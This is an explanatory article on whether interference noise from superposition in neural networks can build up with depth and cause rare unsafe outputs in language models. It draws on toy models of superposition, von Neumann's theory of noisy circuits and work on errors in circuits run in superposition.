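# Interference noise that builds up with network depth as a possible cause of rare unsafe outputs

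## What is interference noise, and why might it matter for safety?

Interference noise is a kind of internal error in artificial neural networks. It arises when a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so that reading one property also picks up small contributions from others. Most of these errors are probably harmless, but they might build up over successive layers and, on a few uncommon inputs, grow large enough to change what the network does. In a language model that people rely on to refuse dangerous requests or to operate software, such a change could be unsafe, and ordinary testing could miss it because it is rare. The full chain of events is a hypothesis, and some parts of it have stronger evidence than others.

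### Networks, features and superposition

A neural network is a calculation made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The number of activations, $D$, is the layer's width, and together they form a vector, or arrow, in a space of $D$ dimensions.

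Modern language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds the result of its calculation back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel. By their count, it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1. Both errors and useful results stay in the stream until another layer deletes them.

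A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. The usual model treats each feature as a direction in activation space, and the network marks the feature as present by adding a vector in that direction. A space with $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with $D$. Using nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than dimensions is called superposition.

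Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present on most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The network could keep more features as sparsity increased, meaning each feature was absent from more inputs, because overlapping directions do little damage when their features rarely occur together.

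In real networks, one direction per feature may be only an approximation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point to quantities in language models that vary along curved surfaces and to concepts that span several dimensions. They also warn against the common shortcut of treating a neuron that responds to several unrelated features as proof of superposition, because rotating a set of perfectly perpendicular directions produces the same effect.

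### How large is the error?

To read a feature, a later layer measures how far the activation vector extends in that feature's direction. If feature $i$ has value $x_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length 1, the result is

$$\text{read}_i = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle$$

where $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle$ is the overlap between two directions: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, negative if they point away from each other. The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, and only active features contribute to it, since the others have value 0.

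The smallest case in the survey by Shi and colleagues has two features in one dimension, one pointing up and the other down. If only one is active, the sign of the activation shows which, and a pair of ReLUs recovers both values exactly. If both are active, they cancel to zero and the network recovers neither. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, the scheme is right on 9,999 inputs in 10,000 but always wrong when both are active. Large networks are much more complicated, but the hypothesis about rare failures requires this same pattern.

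Two random unit vectors in $D$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{D}$, because each vector's squared length is spread over $D$ coordinates and its squared component along any chosen direction averages $1/D$. If $k$ other features are active, each adds an error of about that size, some positive and some negative. These errors partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so their total grows like $\sqrt{k}$ rather than $k$. Reading one feature therefore picks up an error of order $\sqrt{k/D}$. With $k = 100$ active features and a width of $D = 10{,}000$, each overlap is about 0.01 and the total error is about 0.1, against a signal of 1.

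Training does not place directions at random, but *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that overlaps in trained toy networks shrink with width at the same rate as overlaps between random directions. For random directions, *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of the reads. For an absent feature, the distribution is very nearly a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation $\sqrt{k/D}$.

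Whether an error of 0.1 matters depends on what the network does with the number. Suppose a later neuron treats any read above 0.5 as "present" and anything below as "absent". The clean values are 1 and 0, so each lies 0.5 from the threshold, a distance called the margin. An error smaller than the margin leaves the decision unchanged, and a larger one in the wrong direction flips it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use the same idea in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* to define a usable feature, whose read must be within a fixed error of 0 or 1 on every input. They show that being able to separate the "present" cases from the "absent" ones with a line is not enough, because the gap between the two groups may be too thin for the next layer to combine the feature reliably with another.

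In the example, the margin is five standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, they exceed that margin in one direction about once in 3.5 million reads, so a layer holding a million features would still produce about 0.3 false positives per input on average. The rate also depends strongly on how many features the input activates. Activating 400 features instead of 100 doubles the typical error to 0.2 and raises the chance of a false positive on a given read to about 1 in 160.

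All this assumes that the active features are unrelated. If 100 overlaps of 0.01 all had the same sign, they would sum to 1, as large as the signal. Li and colleagues show formally that interference can grow in proportion to $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$ when someone who knows the directions can choose the active features. Features in real text occur in clusters, so the bell curve is least reliable in its tails, where rare failures would lie.

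### Storing features and computing with them

The network described so far only stores features and reads them back. To be useful, it must also combine them, for instance to detect that a message mentions a medicine and asks about a dose. Computation in superposition means performing more of these operations than the network has neurons, on features that already overlap.

A ReLU can compute the logical AND of two features by adding them and subtracting 1. The output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Using one neuron for every pair would be wasteful, so Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of features. To check whether a pair is present, the next layer averages all the neurons connected to both features. Those neurons can also respond to other active features in their subsets, which adds interference beyond that caused by the overlap of the stored directions.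 Averaging keeps this added interference small as long as few features are active.

Errors are also more likely when a neuron combines features. Suppose a neuron adds the reads of two features and compares the sum with 1.5. Without noise, the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so the closest values are still 0.5 from the threshold, but the sum now carries the noise of two reads. By the formulas of Li and colleagues, with the same 100 active features and width of 10,000, the standard deviation rises to about 0.14. When only one of the two features is present, the sum wrongly exceeds 1.5 about once in 5,000 times, compared with an error rate of once in 3.5 million for reading a single absent feature.

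Storing features and running circuits also differ in capacity. For a construction that packs many small circuits into one large network, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025, *Circuits in Superposition 2*) estimate that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number of circuits it can run grows only with the square of the width. Running circuits over several layers adds noise that storage alone does not.

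Networks can learn some computation of this kind without anyone designing it. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs. The signal of an active feature leaked through shared neurons into outputs that should have been zero. The trained network reduced this leak by scaling every output to about 0.81 of its proper size, which also made the active output slightly too small. The training penalised the fourth power of each error, which weights large errors most heavily. This choice matters because an earlier network was trained on squared error for a similar task, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) recounts that other researchers had argued it mostly exploited a quirk of the set-up.

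### A fixed error that looks random

Once training ends, the weights and feature directions are fixed, so the same input produces the same interference every time, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Engineers usually use the word "noise" for something that varies unpredictably, like static on a radio, whereas interference is random only in the sense that the inputs are. Across a large and varied set of inputs, the active features push a given read up or down in ways unrelated to its own feature, and a bell curve describes the result well enough to calculate with. Li and colleagues' model likewise uses one fixed set of directions and a random choice of active features.

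"Noise" also implies that the error serves no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study the unwanted connections that superposition creates between features in different layers. They call these connections real, because they affect the calculation, but "essentially noise", because they don't improve the network's performance. Interference can still have patterns even if it serves no purpose. Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, found interference patterns that two small language models shared, and used them to shift the behaviour of larger models in predictable ways. If some patterns recur across models, treating interference as independent random error will sometimes give the wrong answer.

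Random sampling is another source of variation in language models and is easy to confuse with interference noise. The last layer assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, asking 10,000 times will produce about ten harmful replies, but a tester who always takes the most probable token may see none. By contrast, if interference pushes an internal decision over its threshold on a particular prompt, it does so on every attempt, and repeating a different prompt will not reveal the error. The two interact because interference can shift the probabilities from which the software draws, and each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, where a different set of features is active.

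### The hypothesis in four links

The proposed path from interference to an unsafe output has four links:

1. Existence: trained networks contain interference, in their computations as well as in what they store.
2. Growth: the interference increases with depth, faster than the network removes it.
3. Crossing: on some uncommon inputs, it exceeds the margin of a decision that affects the output.
4. Harm: the altered decision produces an unsafe output, and not merely a wrong or clumsy one.

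Any one of these links could be false even if the others are true. The existence of interference noise has the most direct support, including some from a real, though very small, language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), a note from the AI company Anthropic, examines a one-layer transformer as it completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The correct token after "IN" is "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output token makes "utions" more likely, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers attribute it to the compression of many connections into a narrow residual stream.

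In the same example, no crossing happened because other contributions to the output outweighed the push towards "utions". The connection's measured effect was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential connections from the same token. Errors also can't grow with depth in a one-layer model. In the multi-layer construction of Linsefors and Bushnaq, the error in active circuits accumulates from layer to layer, but a trained network might contain error correction, meaning any mechanism that pushes a slightly wrong internal value back towards the right one. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* cites experiments that suggest large language models have such error correction.

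An error caused by interference is not necessarily harmful. If "utions" had won, the model would have misspelt a chemical. An output is unsafe only if the error reaches one of the comparatively few decisions on which safety depends and pushes it the wrong way. Olah and colleagues thought it likely that work on alignment, the effort to make a model's aims match its developers' intentions, can ignore interference, or at least that interference matters much less there than the connections a network has learned for a purpose. They were not fully convinced, and wrote that the claim needs "serious scrutiny". They also mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network fail. An attacker can search for the most damaging combination of features, whereas the four-link hypothesis requires such combinations to occur in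 ordinary use without anyone looking for them.

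## What does the theory of unreliable circuits say about errors and depth?

The growth of errors with depth was already a pressing problem in computer science in the early 1950s, when a computer contained thousands of vacuum tubes and any of them could misfire. The standard treatment begins with the mathematician John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), five lectures, published in 1956, on whether a machine can compute reliably when each of its parts sometimes fails. The answer bears on the growth link of the hypothesis, but it consists of proofs about idealised machines. These proofs show how depth can affect errors in principle, but they don't measure the effect of interference in a neural network.

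### Errors in a chain of gates

A gate takes a few inputs and produces one output, all of them 0 or 1. In von Neumann's model, every gate computes the right value and then flips it with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, independently of its inputs and of all other gates. A noisy circuit is a network of such gates without loops, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. Only values of $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2 matter, because swapping the output labels of a gate that is usually wrong makes it usually right.

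Suppose a single bit passes through a chain of $L$ gates, each of which should simply copy it. A gate that flips its output with probability $\varepsilon$ behaves exactly like one that works perfectly with probability $1 - 2\varepsilon$ and otherwise ignores its input and tosses a fair coin, since half of the tosses come out right anyway. The bit gets through only if none of the $L$ gates tosses a coin, which has probability $(1 - 2\varepsilon)^L$. In all other cases the output is a coin toss and is wrong half the time, so

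$$\text{error after } L \text{ gates} = \frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^L}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error is about 9% after 10 gates and 43% after 100. After 1,000 gates it is practically 50%, so the output is practically unrelated to the input. Von Neumann considered this loss of relevance a more serious problem than wrong answers themselves.

In the earlier example of a layer with 10,000 dimensions, reading an absent feature went wrong once in 3.5 million times with 100 active features and once in 160 times with 400. If each step in a chain of 100 decisions had the same error rate, and the errors were independent, the result would be wrong about once in 35,000 runs with 100 active features and about 36% of the time with 400.

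### Voting and its limit

Von Neumann's remedy was to compute the same bit three times and take a vote. If each copy is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three copies are, which has probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$. The gate that counts the votes is itself noisy, so one round of voting changes the error as follows:

$$p \;\to\; \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3p^2 - 2p^3)$$

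With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ again, if a bit starts out wrong 20% of the time, successive rounds reduce the error to 11.2%, 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.07%. The error then settles near 1.03% and no longer depends on depth. It can't fall below 1%, because the last gate can always misfire.

Voting stops working when the gates are too noisy. To see where, write the error as $p = 1/2 - b$, where $b$ measures how much better than a coin toss the bit is. Substituting this into the formula gives

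$$b \;\to\; (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(\tfrac{3}{2}b - 2b^3\right)$$

A vote multiplies a small advantage by at most 3/2, and the noise then multiplies it by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The advantage can grow only if $\tfrac{3}{2}(1 - 2\varepsilon) > 1$, which requires $\varepsilon < 1/6$. The error settles near 31% when gates fail 15% of the time, but approaches 50% when they fail 17% of the time.

So far the circuit has only stored a bit. Gates that compute combine different bits, and an error in any input may make the output wrong, so three-input gates can raise the error from $p$ to as much as $\varepsilon + 3p$. Von Neumann alternated stages of computation with stages of voting and proved that the error stays under control if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0073. But each further level of depth tripled the number of gates, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about $2 \times 10^{76}$ times as many,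 a factor he estimated to be somewhat larger than the number of electrons in the universe.

A second design needed far fewer components. It replaces every wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same bit, and reads the bundle as 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on and as 0 if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction. A computing stage roughly adds the errors of the bundles it combines. A restoring stage then shuffles the wires and takes majority votes among many small groups of them, which pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off, whichever is nearer. Apart from new errors, a bundle with 90% of its wires on comes out with about 97% on. For gates that fail 0.5% of the time, von Neumann estimated that an operation malfunctions about 3% of the time with bundles of 1,000 wires and a few times in ten billion with bundles of 10,000. He thought demanding uses would need about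 20,000 wires per bundle, which was impractical for the machines of the time, though he did not think it unreasonable for a nervous system.

### Limits on every possible design

The limit of 1/6 came from one method, and a better design might have avoided it. Pippenger (1988) proved in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise* that some limit below 1/2 applies whatever the gates compute and however they are wired. The proof covers formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. Tomás Feder soon extended it to circuits in general.

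Pippenger tracks information instead of errors. He sets one input to 0 or 1 with equal probability and fixes all the others so that the correct output depends on it. The mutual information between this input and the output is the average number of bits the output reveals about the input. It is 1 if the output always reveals the input and 0 if the two are unrelated. A gate can't add to the information it receives about the input, and its noise destroys some. By the coin-toss argument, at most a fraction $1 - 2\varepsilon$ survives each gate.

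In *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, Evans and Schulman (1999) lowered that fraction to $(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2$, the best possible general bound. Under this bound, at most 0.018 of a bit can reach the end of the chain of 100 copying gates with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The actual amount is about 0.013.

In a larger circuit, an input can reach the output along several paths. Sun (2025) explains in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* that the information that arrives is at most the sum of what the separate paths could carry, and that a path through $L$ gates can carry at most $(1 - 2\varepsilon)^{2L}$. If each gate has $r$ inputs, every extra level can multiply the number of paths by $r$, while noise multiplies what each path carries by $(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2$. How the bound changes with depth therefore depends on the product $r(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2$.

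If the product is greater than 1, additional paths can make up for the loss along each one. If it is at most 1, the total over all paths can't grow with depth, and the inputs have to share it. In a circuit whose answer depends on $n$ inputs, at least one of them can then convey no more than $1/n$ of a bit to the output. With a million inputs, the circuit must be wrong at least 49.9% of the time in its worst case. Setting the product equal to 1 gives the noise level at which reliable computation becomes impossible:

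$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{r}}$$

For three-input gates this is about 21%, compared with 33% from Pippenger's weaker bound.

These figures are upper bounds, and some signals fall far below them. Sun shows that a gate can destroy almost all the information if its correct output is nearly always the same. Suppose a gate should output 1 on only one input in 10,000 and has $\varepsilon = 0.01$. About 99 of every 100 ones it produces are false. Similarly, an error rate that hardly affects a detector for a common feature can make most detections of a rare feature false.

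Hajek and Weller (1991) showed in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that 1/6 is the exact limit on $\varepsilon$ for formulas made of three-input gates. They proved that when $\varepsilon$ is 1/6 or more, no three-input gate preserves a bit better than a majority vote, so every other method fails where voting fails. Using a shallow formula doesn't avoid this limit for functions of many inputs, because a formula that depends on more than $3^{L-1}$ inputs has at least one input $L$ or more gates from the output. For $\varepsilon$ below 1/6, they gave a construction that computes reliably.

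The exact limit depends on the type of gate. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in a paper also called *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found that it is about 8.9% for formulas of two-input NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. The limit rises with the number of inputs. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, proved an equation for odd numbers of inputs that gives a limit of 23% for five inputs and 44% for 101. These results don't settle the exact limit for circuits that are not formulas. With three-input gates, reliable computation is possible below 1/6 (about 17%) and impossible from about 21%. *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) notes that researchers know considerably more about formulas.

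Gates with more inputs tolerate more noise because they can take a majority vote over more copies of the same bit. A neuron in a language model has thousands of inputs, but they protect it from noise only to the extent that they carry the same information with independent errors.

### The cost of reliability

The error rate a circuit can tolerate is much lower than in communication, where a message can get through a noisy line at any error rate below 1/2. Pippenger attributes the difference to the equipment at each end of the line, which communication theory assumes to be perfect. In a noisy circuit, the parts that correct errors can also make errors.

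Correction therefore takes extra depth. The information argument shows that, for a function of many inputs, a noisy circuit must be deeper than a perfect one by a factor of at least $\log r / \log\left(r(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2\right)$. With three-input gates ($r = 3$), the minimum increase is about 4% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 68% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. As Evans and Schulman point out, von Neumann's method also needs only a constant factor of extra depth, so this factor does not grow for deeper calculations.

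Circuits may need far fewer correction layers than known methods use. Pippenger worked out how often a circuit has to vote when $\varepsilon$ is small. A layer of computation roughly triples the error in the worst case, and a layer of voting roughly squares it. Starting from an error near $\varepsilon$, the circuit can compute until the error reaches about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and one vote then brings it back to near $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this allows about three layers of computation for each layer of voting. Hajek and Weller compare the resulting share of correction layers, about 31%, with the best lower bound then available, 0.2%.

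Reliability also takes more gates. If a perfect circuit has $S$ gates and the noisy version may fail with probability at most $\delta$, the number of gates grows by a factor, called the overhead, proportional to $\log(S/\delta)$. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), von Neumann argued for this figure and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made it rigorous. The overhead grows slowly with circuit size. With a million gates and a permitted failure rate of one in a million, making the circuit a thousand times larger raises the overhead by only a quarter. The overhead also depends on the noise. Evans (1994) proved in *Information Theory and Noisy Computation* that the size of a reliable circuit must increase without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1/2.

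### Networks of faulty neurons

Neurons pass on continuous values, which repetition protects much less well than bits. A majority vote among copies of a bit reduces the chance of error exponentially as the number of copies grows. Averaging $N$ copies of a continuous value, each with an independent random error of size $\sigma$, only reduces the error to $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes 10,000 copies, and the remaining error still passes to the next layer.

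Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, proved that a neural network can still compute reliably with faulty neurons. They considered connections that fail and neurons whose output carries bell-curve noise. If ReLU neurons sometimes output 0 but are otherwise exact, taking the median of three copies and repeating the procedure on groups of groups keeps the computation reliable up to a failure rate of about 3.7%. For the bell-curve noise, they used a code from grid cells, brain cells that help an animal track its position.

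The grid code represents a number by its remainders. For instance, 8 leaves remainders of 2, 3, 1 and 8 when divided by 3, 5, 7 and 11. If an error changes the third remainder to 2, 8 still matches three of the four, and no other number from 0 to 14 matches more than two. A decoder that picks the best match recovers 8 and removes the error completely. In the actual construction, each remainder is a continuous quantity with some noise, and the decoder picks the allowed value that best fits all of them.

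If both kinds of fault stay below certain thresholds, a network using this code can simulate any formula of $S$ gates as reliably as desired, with a number of neurons proportional to $S\log(S/\delta)$. For a version with 10 divisors and 3,000 repetitions, Zlokapa and colleagues found thresholds above their estimates of the fault rates in living neurons. The method works because the decoder chooses from a fixed list of allowed values, just as a vote chooses between 0 and 1. A network that needs to preserve an arbitrary continuous value can't reset its errors this way. The proof also relies on deliberately designed weights, so it shows that such networks exist but leaves open whether ordinary training would find one.

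Training can make a model somewhat tolerant of faults if the faults are present from the start. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained thousands of language models with up to about a billion weights on simulated faulty hardware, which dropped different random blocks of numbers from the calculations on each pass. Models trained without faults deteriorated badly when faults were introduced later, while those trained with faults lost almost no further capacity until the fault rate exceeded the one in training. Beyond a certain size, larger models also lost a smaller share of their capacity to the faults. The researchers conjecture that suitably trained models can be fault-tolerant at any size, but say settling the question would take far larger experiments.

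These were hardware faults, not interference. Interference is present throughout ordinary training, so a network has a chance to adapt to its common forms. It has much less chance to adapt to interference from combinations of features that almost never occur in the training data.

### The assumptions behind these results

In all of these models, errors build up with depth unless the signal is restored along the way and the fault rate stays below a threshold. Gács (1986) wrote that, as a general rule, information stored in noisy machines decays and "must be actively maintained".

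Interference of typical size does not by itself put a network above the threshold. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, both error rates for reading one feature are below even von Neumann's strict limit of 0.0073. Combining two features when 400 features are active raises the rate to about 4%, which is above that limit but well below 1/6. Whether errors grow with depth therefore depends less on these average rates than on whether trained networks restore their values and whether the theory's assumptions hold for interference.

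The most important assumption is that faults are independent. If three copies of a bit are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, a fault-free majority vote is wrong about once in 3,400 times. If the copies always fail together, the vote is wrong once in 100 times, no better than a single copy. Von Neumann acknowledged that it would be much more realistic to let faults depend on one another and on the state of the network, but he kept the simpler assumption. The restoring stages in his lectures also need a random shuffle of the wires, because errors that stay together can amplify instead of cancelling. In a superposed network, one set of active features causes all the interference on a given input, which makes independence doubtful.

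The models also give every gate the same fixed error rate. Hajek and Weller's construction relies on gates that fail with a probability of exactly $\varepsilon$. If some gates may be more reliable than that, the guarantee of success holds only up to 8.4% noise instead of 16.7%, because a design built for a certain amount of noise can fail with less. Interference, by contrast, varies from one input to the next because it rises with the number of active features.

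The theory also assumes that the designer can add as many redundant components as necessary. Superposition leaves little room for them, because restoration needs the same space as other features.

Finally, the classical models place the randomness in the gates. Evans and Schulman define a circuit's error probability as the probability of a wrong output on its worst input, so a reliable circuit is usually right on each input, and running it again gives an independent chance of success. Interference is the same every time a network runs on the same input, so a low error rate is an average over inputs. A network with a 0.01% error rate could fail every time on the same 0.01% of inputs.

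## How fast does interference grow from layer to layer?

Interference grows with depth if each layer passes on the errors it receives and adds new ones. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq calculated both effects for a network they designed so that they would know every circuit in it. They found that errors grow slowly as long as the unused circuits stay inactive, and very fast otherwise. This result applies only to networks of this design.

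### Many small circuits in one network

The design runs $T$ small neural networks, or circuits, inside one large network with $D$ neurons per layer. Each circuit has $c$ neurons per layer and performs its own task. If $D$ were at least $Tc$, each circuit could have its own neurons and nothing would interfere. Linsefors and Bushnaq study the case where $D$ is smaller, so circuits have to share neurons. This only works if few circuits run at once, so at most $z$ are active on any input. The idle ones receive zeros and should output zeros.

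Suppose the large network has $D = 10{,}000$ neurons per layer and must run $T = 5{,}000$ circuits of $c = 10$ neurons, with $z = 2$ active at a time. Together the circuits have 50,000 neurons per layer, five times as many as the network. If each circuit had its own neurons, only 1,000 circuits would fit.

To limit the damage from sharing, the design copies each circuit neuron onto $S$ neurons of the large network, and the next layer averages the copies. With $S = 6$, each neuron in the example is shared by 30 circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq assign the copies so that any two circuits overlap in at most one of the six copies. An active circuit can therefore disturb another by at most a sixth of its signal. They also reshuffle the assignment at every layer, because otherwise the same circuits would keep disturbing each other and the errors would be much larger.

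About 3.6% of pairs of circuits overlap in the example. The root mean square leak from one circuit to another, over all pairs including those that don't overlap, is $\sqrt{c/D}$, or about 0.03 for a signal of size 1. This figure doesn't depend on the number of copies, because more copies make leaks smaller but more common.

### What the first calculation missed

*Circuits in Superposition* (2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presented an earlier version of the idea. It estimated that interference in a single layer stays small if the large network has enough weights. It then argued that nearly correct inputs to a layer produce nearly correct outputs, so the same estimate should hold at every depth.

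That step was wrong because the estimate left out the small errors left over in all the other circuits, which the next layer also reads. It covered only the interference that active circuits cause with their correct values. One reader repeated the calculation and got the same noise for one layer, but found that it "grows too much from layer to layer". Apollo Research later added a correction and noted that the main conclusions hardly change. The number of circuits that fit still depends on the number of weights in the large network, not the number of neurons.

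The leftover errors matter so much because a circuit's weights stay in the network when the circuit is inactive. The Apollo Research discussion explains that the noise therefore depends on all $T$ circuits, not mainly on the few active ones. In the example, each neuron adds up inputs through the weights of 30 circuits, and each of those sets of weights picks up a little of both active circuits, so the neuron receives 60 contributions, of which at most two are wanted.

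### Three kinds of error

Linsefors and Bushnaq define the error as the difference between what a circuit would compute on its own and what the next layer reads from the large network. They split this error into three parts.

The embedding overlap error arises when correct values in active circuits spill into other circuits through shared neurons. With $z$ active circuits, an idle circuit receives $z$ independent leaks of typical size $\sqrt{c/D}$, for a total of $\sqrt{zc/D}$, or about 0.045 in the example. An active circuit receives one fewer leak because it can't interfere with itself, so its overlap error is about 0.03.

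The propagation error is what a layer makes of errors that were already present in the layer before. Every circuit may now carry an error, including the thousands of idle ones, and each can leak into any circuit that shares a neuron with it. If nothing blocks them, $T$ independent leaks of relative size $\sqrt{c/D}$ add up to

$$\text{new error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{Tc}{D}} \times \text{previous error}$$

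Superposition requires $Tc$ to be greater than $D$, so this factor is always greater than 1. In the example it is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24.

The ReLU activation error occurs when interference switches a neuron on that should be off, or off when it should be on. This doesn't increase the total, because the other two estimates already count the full interference, and the resulting error in the output is smaller than that. Suppose a neuron's clean input is −0.2, so its output should be 0, and interference adds 0.3. The output becomes 0.1, which is an error of 0.1. If the clean input is 0.2 and interference subtracts 0.3, the output is 0 when it should be 0.2, which is an error of 0.2.

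### Why the largest error appears in layer 2

The input, which Linsefors and Bushnaq call layer 0, has no errors. They can also arrange the inputs so that the first multiplication by each circuit's weights causes no interference. Layer 1 therefore has only the embedding overlap error, which is about 0.045 in each idle circuit and 0.03 in each active one.

In layer 2, the errors in the idle circuits leak back into the active ones. Each error is small, but there are almost 5,000 idle circuits, and together they give each active circuit an error of about $2.24 \times 0.045 = 0.1$, three times the overlap error in the active circuits of layer 1. Interference therefore arises mainly when signal leaks from active circuits into idle ones and returns one layer later as noise.

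Interference can't build up from layer to layer in a network with only one layer of computation, so experiments on such networks can miss the problem. Linsefors trained small one-layer networks and found that their circuits spread over many neurons. When she added noise to the inputs, to imitate what a later layer would receive, each circuit connected to only a few neurons, as the theory predicts for a network that has to keep noise out. She describes these experiments as preliminary, and she trained the networks on squared error, which may not encourage superposition.

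### Slow growth and fast growth

After layer 2, the growth of the error depends on what happens in the idle circuits. If they pass their errors on freely, the error grows by a factor of 2.24 again at every layer. In the example, it grows from 0.1 in layer 2 to 0.22, 0.5 and 1.1 in the next three layers, so by layer 5 it is larger than the signal.

The design prevents this by using the flat part of the ReLU below zero. It adds a negative constant to the inputs of each circuit's neurons, so a small positive error in an idle circuit leaves the total below zero and the output at exactly zero. Errors can then pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using, which are about 1.2% of the neurons in the example with six copies. A new overlap error still appears in the idle circuits at every layer, but it no longer builds up there.

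An active circuit can't get rid of its noise in this way, because a neuron that lets a signal through also lets through the noise on top of it. At each layer, an active circuit keeps its old error and receives a new one of typical size 0.1 from the idle circuits. The new errors are roughly independent, so their squares add, and the error in active circuits at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{error}_\ell \approx \sqrt{\frac{(\ell - 1)\, z\, T c^2}{D^2}} \qquad \text{for } \ell \geq 2$$

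This growth is much slower. In the example, the error is 0.1 at layer 2, 0.2 at layer 5, and 0.5 at layer 26.

The formula also shows that depth and the number of active circuits have the same effect on the error. An input that activates eight circuits instead of the usual two already has an error of 0.2 at layer 2, which an ordinary input reaches at layer 5.

About 20% of neurons are active in the language model GPT-2, whereas the design might seem to predict that nearly all neurons in a real network are silent most of the time. Linsefors and Bushnaq reply that several active neurons can also produce a flat response together. For instance, $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ is flat below 0 and above 1. They still tentatively expect each circuit to use only a small share of the neurons.

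### From the size of the error to the chance of failure

Slow growth in the error can still mean fast growth in the number of failures. Suppose a decision in an active circuit has a margin of 0.5, and the error follows a bell curve. The chance that the error exceeds the margin in the harmful direction then rises as follows, ignoring the constants that the formulas leave out:

| Layer | Error if idle circuits pass noise on | Error if idle circuits block noise | Chance of crossing the margin if they block it |
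|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3 in 10 million |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.20 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.30 | 5 in 100 |

The error only doubles between layers 2 and 5, but the chance of a crossing rises by a factor of about 20,000, as it did in the earlier example when the number of active features went from 100 to 400.

The weights are fixed, so these probabilities describe how failures are spread over inputs. There are about 12.5 million ways to choose two active circuits out of 5,000, and either circuit in a pair might fail, which gives about 25 million cases. If the error depended only on which circuits were active, and not on the values inside them, then under the bell curve about seven of these cases would cross the margin at layer 2 and about 155,000 at layer 5.

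Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate the worst case in the same way. The largest of $n$ independent draws from a bell curve is typically about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations from the centre, where log is the natural logarithm. For 25 million draws this is 5.8, so the worst error in the example is about 0.58 at layer 2, which is already more than the margin. Leaving out constants and the effect of further layers, their general estimate is

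$$\text{worst error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{z^2\, T \log(T)\, c^2}{D^2}}$$

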